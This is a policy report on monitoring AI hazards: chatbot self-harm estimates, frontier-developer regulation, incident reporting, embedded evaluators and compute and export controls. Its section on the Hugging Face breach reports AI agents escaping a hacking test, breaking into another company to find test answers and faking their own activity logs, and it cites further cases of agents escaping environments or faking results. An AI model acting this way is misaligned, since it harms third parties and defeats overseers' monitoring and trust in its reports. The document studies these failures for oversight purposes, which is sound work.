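Comparing two periods puts the hazard on one of four trajectories. It is *escalating* if exposure and harm per use are both rising, *mitigating* if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, *concentrating* if fewer people are exposed but harm per use is rising, and *receding* if both are falling. The term "concentrating" here is unrelated to C(k). If the evidence can't separate these trajectories, the trajectory is "unclassifiable".

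No direct measurement existed for the chatbot question, so Mengesha and colleagues combined partial sources. They used ChatGPT's user numbers and share of web traffic to estimate that weekly American users of all chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that percentage to every chatbot and estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

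To estimate harm, they needed the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. Using OpenAI's published test results for successive models, they estimated this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gave estimates of 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to 1.7 ÷ 3, or about 0.57 of its earlier level. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its conclusion is right.) The result is "mitigating". When the researchers allowed for errors in their estimates, "mitigating" had a probability of 58.6%, against 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

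Counting incidents would have suggested the opposite, because the AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, an apparent sixfold increase. These small counts also show how little of this harm reaches a database, since newspapers are likely to report a death but rarely hear about a bad conversation that the user never mentioned.

The totals in the millions are less reliable than the trend. OpenAI's test results came from conversations it described as challenging, so applying them to all conversations about self-harm probably overstates the number of bad replies. The trend is also uncertain, because it is based on the assumption that every chatbot improved at the same rate as ChatGPT. Services built around invented characters, which are popular with teenagers, may have improved less, and monitoring only the average would miss this.

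The method works least well for deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues also tried it on cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could classify neither, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and their failures usually go unreported.

### How a concentrated hazard spreads

As training gets cheaper, more organisations can build a model of a given size, so a hazard that comes with models of that size will spread to more developers. Epoch AI counted only two models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP by 2020, but over 40 released in 2023 alone. It projects tens to hundreds of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that pace, a training run that costs $100 million in computing today would cost about $27 million in five years, before any savings from better methods.

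The largest developers may still pull further ahead in total compute. Epoch AI illustrates this with a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, so their share would double in two and a half years. Hazards that need enormous amounts of compute could become more concentrated even as older abilities spread.

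**Open-weight release.** Releasing a model's weights spreads its hazards much faster, because one company's model can be on thousands of machines within days. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months as of October 2026. If that gap holds, a monitor who finds a dangerous hacking ability at a frontier developer has about half a year before anyone can download a model with similar ability. Epoch AI's researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

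How widely a hazard has spread also determines whether anyone can stop it once a monitor has found it. Abraham and colleagues contrast self-driving cars with deepfakes. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber stopped all its autonomous driving, and regulators knew which company to contact. But programmers had copied deepfake tools thousands of times before any authority took an interest, and no one can recall those copies.

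**Agents built by third parties.** A model can stay on its developer's servers and still spread hazards, because other companies build products on it. Each product adds its own instructions, and an agent may be able to send emails or spend money. UK researchers have examined 177,000 tools that such agents can use. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a survey of 1,494 software developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Half of them used both open and closed models, and 29% used only open ones. But 51% of those using open models ran them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

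When thousands of products send requests to one hosted model, the hazards are spread across those products, but many of the records are in one place. With downloaded models, the records are spread out too.

Even misuse of downloaded tools may have to pass through a few large companies to reach a victim. A fraudster who clones a grandson's voice on his own laptop, for example, still has to reach the grandmother by phone and get the money out through a bank. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake risk, as they measured it, fell significantly after TikTok introduced a policy against deepfakes in August 2020. The fall is weak evidence, because the database was recording only about one deepfake incident every five months at that time.

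## Watching developers

Frontier developers are few, and they hold the best records of hazards such as stolen model files and failed tests. A monitor that concentrates on them depends on what they choose to test, log and, in most cases, disclose.

### The case for a few large companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that American law on frontier AI should apply mainly to large developers as organisations, instead of to particular models or uses. They are writing about whom a law should cover, but most of their argument also applies to choosing what to monitor, because they think the law's main purpose, at least for now, is to gather evidence about risk.

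Some risks arise where users can't see them. A model might learn during training to deceive people, and someone who later uses it to draft emails has little chance of finding out. Other risks come from how a company is run rather than from its models. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent both. An inspector could test every model the company had released without discovering any of these problems.

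Risks can also come from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that has a very capable agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a much weaker model with some. Each might pass its own safety test even though using them together is dangerous. A monitor would have to look at the whole company to notice that it has both.

They also argue that companies change more slowly than their products. A drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, so American regulators approve drugs one at a time. A bank offers its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, so regulators largely supervise the bank itself. Frontier AI looks more like banking, because developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models. It is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one, but a monitor can avoid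 that question by asking a company every three months what its most capable systems can now do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using a spending trigger to decide which companies a law covers. Their illustrative version would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. A start-up with a budget of $30 million would have no paperwork to do, and the government could use its few experts where they matter most. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a spending trigger to a compute threshold, partly because training compute is a poor guide to what newer models can do.

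A company that spends $1.2 billion a year might try to escape the limit by splitting the work equally among three subsidiaries, each spending $400 million, well under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already deal with this trick by treating businesses under common control as one, and that a company at the frontier could hardly try it unnoticed. That seems right for American companies, but it is less reassuring for foreign ones whose accounts an American regulator can't inspect.

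### What the argument leaves open

The public relies on large developers to find out what their own systems can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that this reliance "may be disturbing", but they expect it to continue even with strong regulation and many more independent testers. It can fail, as it did with the visa applications, when Anthropic had the evidence in its logs for months before anybody looked.

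A badly designed rule could make companies test even less. If a law covered only companies whose models had shown a dangerous ability, the easiest way to avoid the law would be not to test for that ability. Basing coverage on spending removes this incentive, because a company can't lower its spending by skipping a test. But covered companies would still have a reason to test less if they had to report more when they found more.

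A $1 billion trigger also misses everyone who spends less, including someone who modifies an open-weight model on rented chips for perhaps a few thousand dollars. Open-weight models follow the frontier closely, so such people may soon have an ability that a monitor has only just found at a large developer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that watching large developers may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, and they write that "we do not have any very good answer" about how to handle the rest. They would still watch the frontier, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there, and they would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure from everyone else. Their argument gives a monitor good reason to start with developers, but little help in deciding how much effort to keep for other targets.

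### What three state laws make visible

Three American states now oblige frontier developers to disclose some of what they know. California's law, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting the California law into practice, explains the thinking behind it. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, makes them disclose evidence about how well these work, and lets government bodies check. (The guide's advisers included Ball, who now works at OpenAI.)

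SB 53 defines two categories of developer, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Compute therefore determines which developers the law covers, and company size determines how much they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a mixture of this kind could be a sensible intermediate step.

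| What the developer must provide | Who must provide it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed at least once a year |
| Published report on a model | All frontier developers | Before release of a new or substantially changed model |
| Report of a critical safety incident, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
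| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, to the same office | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company proposes in writing |

The law also protects employees who disclose such risks. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue.

SB 53 doesn't require outside audits. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required them every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

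**Critical safety incidents.** The three states define this term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. There are four kinds:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
2. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
3. A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or that damage exceeds $1 billion.
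4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Except for the deception category, all of these apply only after somebody is hurt or the damage is enormous. Thieves could copy the weights of the world's most capable model, and the developer would have no incident to report until the theft led to an injury. This is strange, because a warning soon after a theft can usually still do some good. Arnold and Llerena want reports of thefts and losses of control even when nobody has been harmed, and they point out that the government will already have heard about an incident by the time it has killed 50 people.

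*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. California, New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for reports on the risks of internal use.

A quarterly schedule is slow for this purpose. If a company uses a model internally for six weeks before releasing it, the chance that a summary falls due in that time is 46% (6 of 13 weeks), so the state would more often than not get its summary after the public got the model. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would include an argument that using the model is safe, and regulators would receive the details about possible insider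 threats in confidence.

Arnold and Llerena observe that some state laws also restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use. A report about a model's hacking ability could therefore reach an Illinois state agency without reaching the federal officials who deal with national security.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. No human had told them to go there. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. Almost everything a monitor would have wanted to see was inside OpenAI, so the case is a good test of monitoring developers.

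The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| July 4–5 | Agents' activity causes an outage. Security staff start repairs without understanding what the team saw in May, and testing later resumes. |
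| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in. |
| July 19 | An automatic alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity, and staff begin stopping the tests. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents with the break-in. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public. |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its monitoring software picked out the intrusion from ordinary traffic, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had already begun to contain it when the two companies made contact. But Hugging Face could not trace the attack to its source, a test at OpenAI. It recognised the work of an autonomous agent and guessed that somebody was using either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model.

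OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had seen the first signs nearly eight weeks before the July 19 alert, but the people handling July's outage didn't realise what they meant. The company has since admitted that it responded poorly to early warnings. It already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This result may overstate the software's ability, since OpenAI already knew what the behaviour looked like when it ran the check.

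METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI invited to investigate, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Anthropic had found nothing like this in its own cybersecurity incidents. A monitor that relies on a developer's logs now has to consider whether people or agents could have altered them.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 37-page account in August, and that METR and Redwood published 91 pages the same day. The outside investigation covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning signs in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled its own inquiry. Their work therefore did not cover why a warning in May led to no action until July,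 which is the question most useful to a monitor.

At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception category could apply, which has several conditions.

Arnold and Llerena went through the conditions in July. One was that the models had deceived OpenAI. They had certainly got around its restrictions, but it wasn't yet public whether they had tried to hide this. The faked logs, which came to light in August, make deception easier to argue. Another condition was that the event had happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. It probably had, since OpenAI had wanted to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and hadn't planned an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to assess was that the event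 had to demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk. Nobody could judge that without knowing how hard the escape had been or what instructions the models had, and a report would supply those details.

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under an older law, the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public about it, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. He counts the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement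 with four firms*. OpenAI may defeat these allegations, but the old consumer law let the state act on a breach when its new AI law hadn't entitled it to a report. The state could do this only because two companies had chosen to make the breach public.

### Repairing the reporting rules

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, makes seven proposals:

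1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover what models do during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which would protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports.
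7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The duty to report near misses in testing would probably have mattered most for the Hugging Face breach. The unauthorised internet access in May seems to have hurt nobody, so SB 53 did not cover it. If it had, with the usual 15-day deadline, a report would have been due around June 10, a month before the break-in. However, the deadline runs from discovery, and one team at OpenAI had seen the signs while the people in charge of July's response had not understood them. Lawmakers would have to specify whose knowledge counts as discovery, because otherwise a company could gain time by communicating badly.

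Requiring independent investigation would have helped fill the gaps in the METR and Redwood inquiry, as long as investigators could set their own scope. With better tracing of agents, Hugging Face could have known whom to call several days earlier.

Misbehaviour in tests is common enough that officials could receive a large number of reports. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Near misses would add many more. If five companies each filed 40 reports a month, and each report took an official three hours to read and follow up, the work would take 600 hours a month, or about four full-time staff. A state could afford their salaries, but it would be harder to find four people who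 understand the reports.

Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to make reporting less burdensome. A company in the middle of an emergency could send a short notice and explain fully later. It could report minor events periodically, and the law could let it anonymise and combine them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists uses for the reports beyond preventing a repeat of the same accident, including testing whether safety measures work and helping insurers estimate risks.

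The harder objection is that a company may suffer for reporting honestly. Arnold and Llerena warn that, while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. The California lawsuit will strengthen that impression among other companies. In August, OpenAI published its long account of what went wrong. The attorney general announced an investigation in September, and the suit followed in November.

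Safe harbours are meant to address this problem. IAPS's 2024 proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, recommended protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. If the protection were too broad, a careless company could escape liability by reporting its own mistakes. A narrower version could bar the report from being used as evidence in court but leave the company liable for any harm that others can prove independently. Nobody knows how much more candid either version would make companies, so GovAI has good reason to suggest pilots first.

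A safe harbour also can't make a company report what it never looked for. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no legal minimum standard, companies have a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it. OpenAI has proposed one remedy. In August it asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for conduct that could breach other companies' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would be useful, although its expense would fall mostly on OpenAI's competitors, because OpenAI now requires similar monitoring for its own most capable models.

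### Evaluators inside the company

Another way to rely less on companies is to give outsiders inside access. METR tried a version of this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from agents that these companies used internally over one month. This is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, since the assessment covered companies over a set period instead of waiting for a model release.

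Since then, companies have begun to let evaluators work on their premises for longer, though on quite different terms. The table compares three arrangements: METR's at Anthropic, announced in October; Apollo Research's at OpenAI, announced in November; and an earlier pilot at OpenAI by METR and Redwood. Apollo, a research group, studies whether models secretly work against their developers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) |
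|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Two people for three weeks |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Internal code and documents, with an escort on site |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; with others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first | Some technical staff |
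| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; claims from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | A broad summary; the 61-page report stays private |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain how cuts affect its conclusions | OpenAI could make cuts, and the evaluators could not independently disclose them |

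The terms at Anthropic come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The terms of the pilot come from The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo's own account of its terms appears in the blogger thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

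The pilot is the best evidence so far that this kind of access is worth having. In three weeks, two visiting evaluators found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. No reporting law would have revealed these weaknesses, because a company can't report what it hasn't found. OpenAI has told the evaluators that it fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they have not checked. The public has only the summary, and readers couldn't tell if OpenAI had removed something important from it.

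OpenAI's newer program involves four groups. Apollo is studying whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. METR is examining alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

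In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, doubts that the company has delivered it. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read staff Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

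The Hugging Face breach shows why the rules about conversations matter. An engineer who saw agents reach the internet in May might be uneasy that nothing has happened since. Under Anthropic's terms, she could mention it to someone from METR over lunch. Under Apollo's terms, if she isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation can continue, and she may decide to keep quiet. If she does talk, Apollo can't publish her account unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds other proof, but it can tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

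Access alone doesn't make an evaluator independent. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Unlike banks, though, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. According to Infobae, Anthropic thinks an evaluator must meet four conditions: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Some of its own evaluators aren't free to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval first, although CNA reports that the company may widen SecureBio's rights later.

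Relying so heavily on one organization is also a risk. METR assessed four developers in the spring, investigated the Hugging Face breach, took part in the OpenAI pilot, and now has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI. It has earned that trust, but if it overlooks something, much of what the public knows about frontier developers will have the same gap.

### Whether evaluators become compulsory

So far, American companies admit evaluators by choice. OpenAI says its use of four assessors is partly a response to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that commits six companies to hiring outside auditors by the end of 2026. A company might still satisfy the accord by hiring a friendly auditor and giving it little access.

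The main attempt to put such duties into federal law is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published its provisions in June as part of a larger draft, and the bill followed on July 23. It would make frontier developers publish safety information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Trahan's office said the original version would have put the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

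Trahan has since revised the bill, and it no longer overrides stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would come closest to Anthropic's comparison with banks, because companies would no longer choose their own examiners.

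None of these is law. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what form their work on AI will take. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, companies could keep choosing their own evaluators until September 2028.

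## Watching compute

A developer can keep its plans secret, but a large training run needs thousands of chips, a building to hold them and a great deal of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that compute is easier to oversee than data, algorithms or finished models because outsiders can detect it by its size and power use, governments can restrict who gets the chips, and engineers can count the operations.

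A monitor can use compute as both a filter and a lookout. A compute threshold is a filter for choosing which AI developers to examine, much as a road authority might stop every lorry over 40 tonnes for inspection. Records of who rents chips, what the chips are doing, how much power they draw and where they are can serve as a lookout, like a camera the authority might put on a bridge to see what goes past.

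### The threshold as a filter

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

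The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it works early. A developer has to book its chips before it starts training, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use months before there is a model to test. A monitor can use that time to ask about security and planned tests. The threshold also exempts nearly all developers. A university laboratory that ran 64 H100 chips for a year at 40% of their top speed would use about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8% of the EU's threshold.

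But a fixed threshold goes out of date quickly. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier systems doubles about every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a training run that was exceptional when lawmakers chose the threshold may be ordinary two years later. The AI Act allows for updates to its threshold but has no formula for them. One group of researchers has recommended raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly.

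Raising the threshold would keep a small regulator from having to supervise dozens of unremarkable models, but it would do nothing about dangerous models that fall below it. Suppose company A trains a mediocre model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Company B uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a smaller model, mostly on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. B then uses another 5 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning on hacking exercises, and lets the finished model calculate for an hour before it answers. B's model could easily be better at hacking, but its training compute totals only 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the EU's threshold would pick out A's model instead.

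Counting every stage of training towards the total, including the hacking exercises, would not change this result. Counting the hour of calculation would be even harder, because it happens after training and can vary between users. Bengio and colleagues found that recent progress has come increasingly from these later stages of training and longer calculations, so the filter is probably becoming less effective.

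A threshold therefore helps a monitor decide whom to question first, but it is a poor reason to ignore anyone below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would catch a rich company with a small model, but B might not be rich. A monitor could cover some of the gap by testing any model that performs unusually well in hacking or biology, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

The filter also relies on developers to report their compute honestly. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, and none has an independent technical means of checking them or of finding undeclared runs. A lookout could help by comparing declared compute with cloud bills. At 40% of the chips' top speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours (an H100-hour is one H100 chip running for one hour). If a developer declares 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which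 would take about 5.6 million H100-hours, but its cloud company has billed it for 12 million, somebody should ask what the rest were for. They may have been used for failed experiments or for running older models.

### Asking who the customer is

The simplest way to monitor compute is for cloud companies to keep a list of their customers. Their know-your-customer checks can also cover who owns and runs a customer's business and what the chips are for. Biden's order called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Ansari describes a further proposal by the researchers Egan and Heim, in which a cloud company would add up the chip-hours each customer uses and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a regulatory threshold. Using only its own invoices, the company could warn a customer at 3.5 million H100-hours, halfway to 10²⁵ FLOP.

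These checks give a monitor the names it needs to ask further questions, but they are much weaker evidence of what the chips are used for. If a new company says it is renting 5,000 chips for drug discovery, the cloud provider can confirm that the customer exists and employs chemists, but that doesn't establish what the chips are doing. The checks also don't cover developers that use their own data centers, because no cloud provider is involved.

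Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that developers are also beginning to link data centers in different regions into single clusters. Training spread over many sites is harder to recognise from any one of them.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For several years, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A rule from the US export control agency to close this route took effect on November 19, 2026, while the agency was still collecting public comments.

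The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips if the seller has "knowledge" that they will be used in a data center that gives a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 countries under such an embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. "Knowledge" includes awareness that this use is highly probable.

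**What counts as significant.** The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, would exceed the limit. Five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks would also exceed it.

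TPP measures speed, while the thresholds in Europe and California measure a total, so the two can only be compared by adding time. Take 750 H100s, each with a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assume that they achieve 40% of it:

750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 1.06 years

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10.6 years

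A customer at the limit would therefore need about a year to reach the EU's threshold and more than ten years to reach California's. A developer that wanted to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would need about 29,000 H100s, 38 times the limit. Biden's order was much less strict about cluster size, asking cloud companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at top speed.

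**Linked data centers.** The rule adds together data centers that work as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes these as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A digital link between them is enough. If an operator gives one Chinese customer 300 H100s in each of Johor, Bangkok and São Paulo, each site is well below the limit of 758, but if the sites are linked, their total of 900 exceeds it.

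An American firm that wants to sell servers to a data center in Malaysia, for example, must ask the data center for information about its customer checks, including whether people or companies in Macau or the embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data center refuses or can't answer, the seller is presumed to know about a forbidden use and must resolve the doubt before shipping. Even when no licence is needed, the seller must warn the buyer that one may be required later, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

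The rule also applies when a data center's customer is a middleman, such as a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one or supplies it with models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A data center that takes on such customers after its chips arrive needs its own licence. Data centers that already had such customers when the rule took effect have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they may be unable to buy more chips.

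The rule could give the US government much better information about who rents large amounts of compute abroad. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency thinks the risk of diversion is high. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt, but whoever ships to them must report the parties, products, quantities and dates every month. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare the two sets of figures to look for chips that arrived in Malaysia but do not seem to be using electricity there.

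However, the rule is poorly suited to monitoring AI hazards generally, because it checks where a customer comes from. A French start-up that trained a dangerous model in Malaysia would pass every check, and so would the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face breach. The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country is not an export. It also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, if the companies involved file reports on them.

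Its legal basis is also uncertain. The agency used to advise that export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity, since the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. It also supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) makes both points.

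The agency now also argues that an older control has, since 2023, banned those rentals in which a Chinese company is the data center's main user. This may discourage disclosure, because an operator that applies for a licence to continue such a rental could be giving the agency evidence of three years of violations. OpenAI's experience in California may also make operators wary of disclosing.

### Reading what the chips are doing

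To bill customers and catch fraud, cloud companies already record the type of chip each customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity it takes. A program can also use these records to guess what the chips are doing. Ansari reports that earlier programs of this kind recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested them against customers trying to hide their training.

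Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since done so in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They built a classifier that separates training jobs from all others. Once a second, it reads nine counters built into Nvidia chips, which measure things like the chip's activity, memory use, temperature and power draw. It does not read the customer's code, data or model weights.

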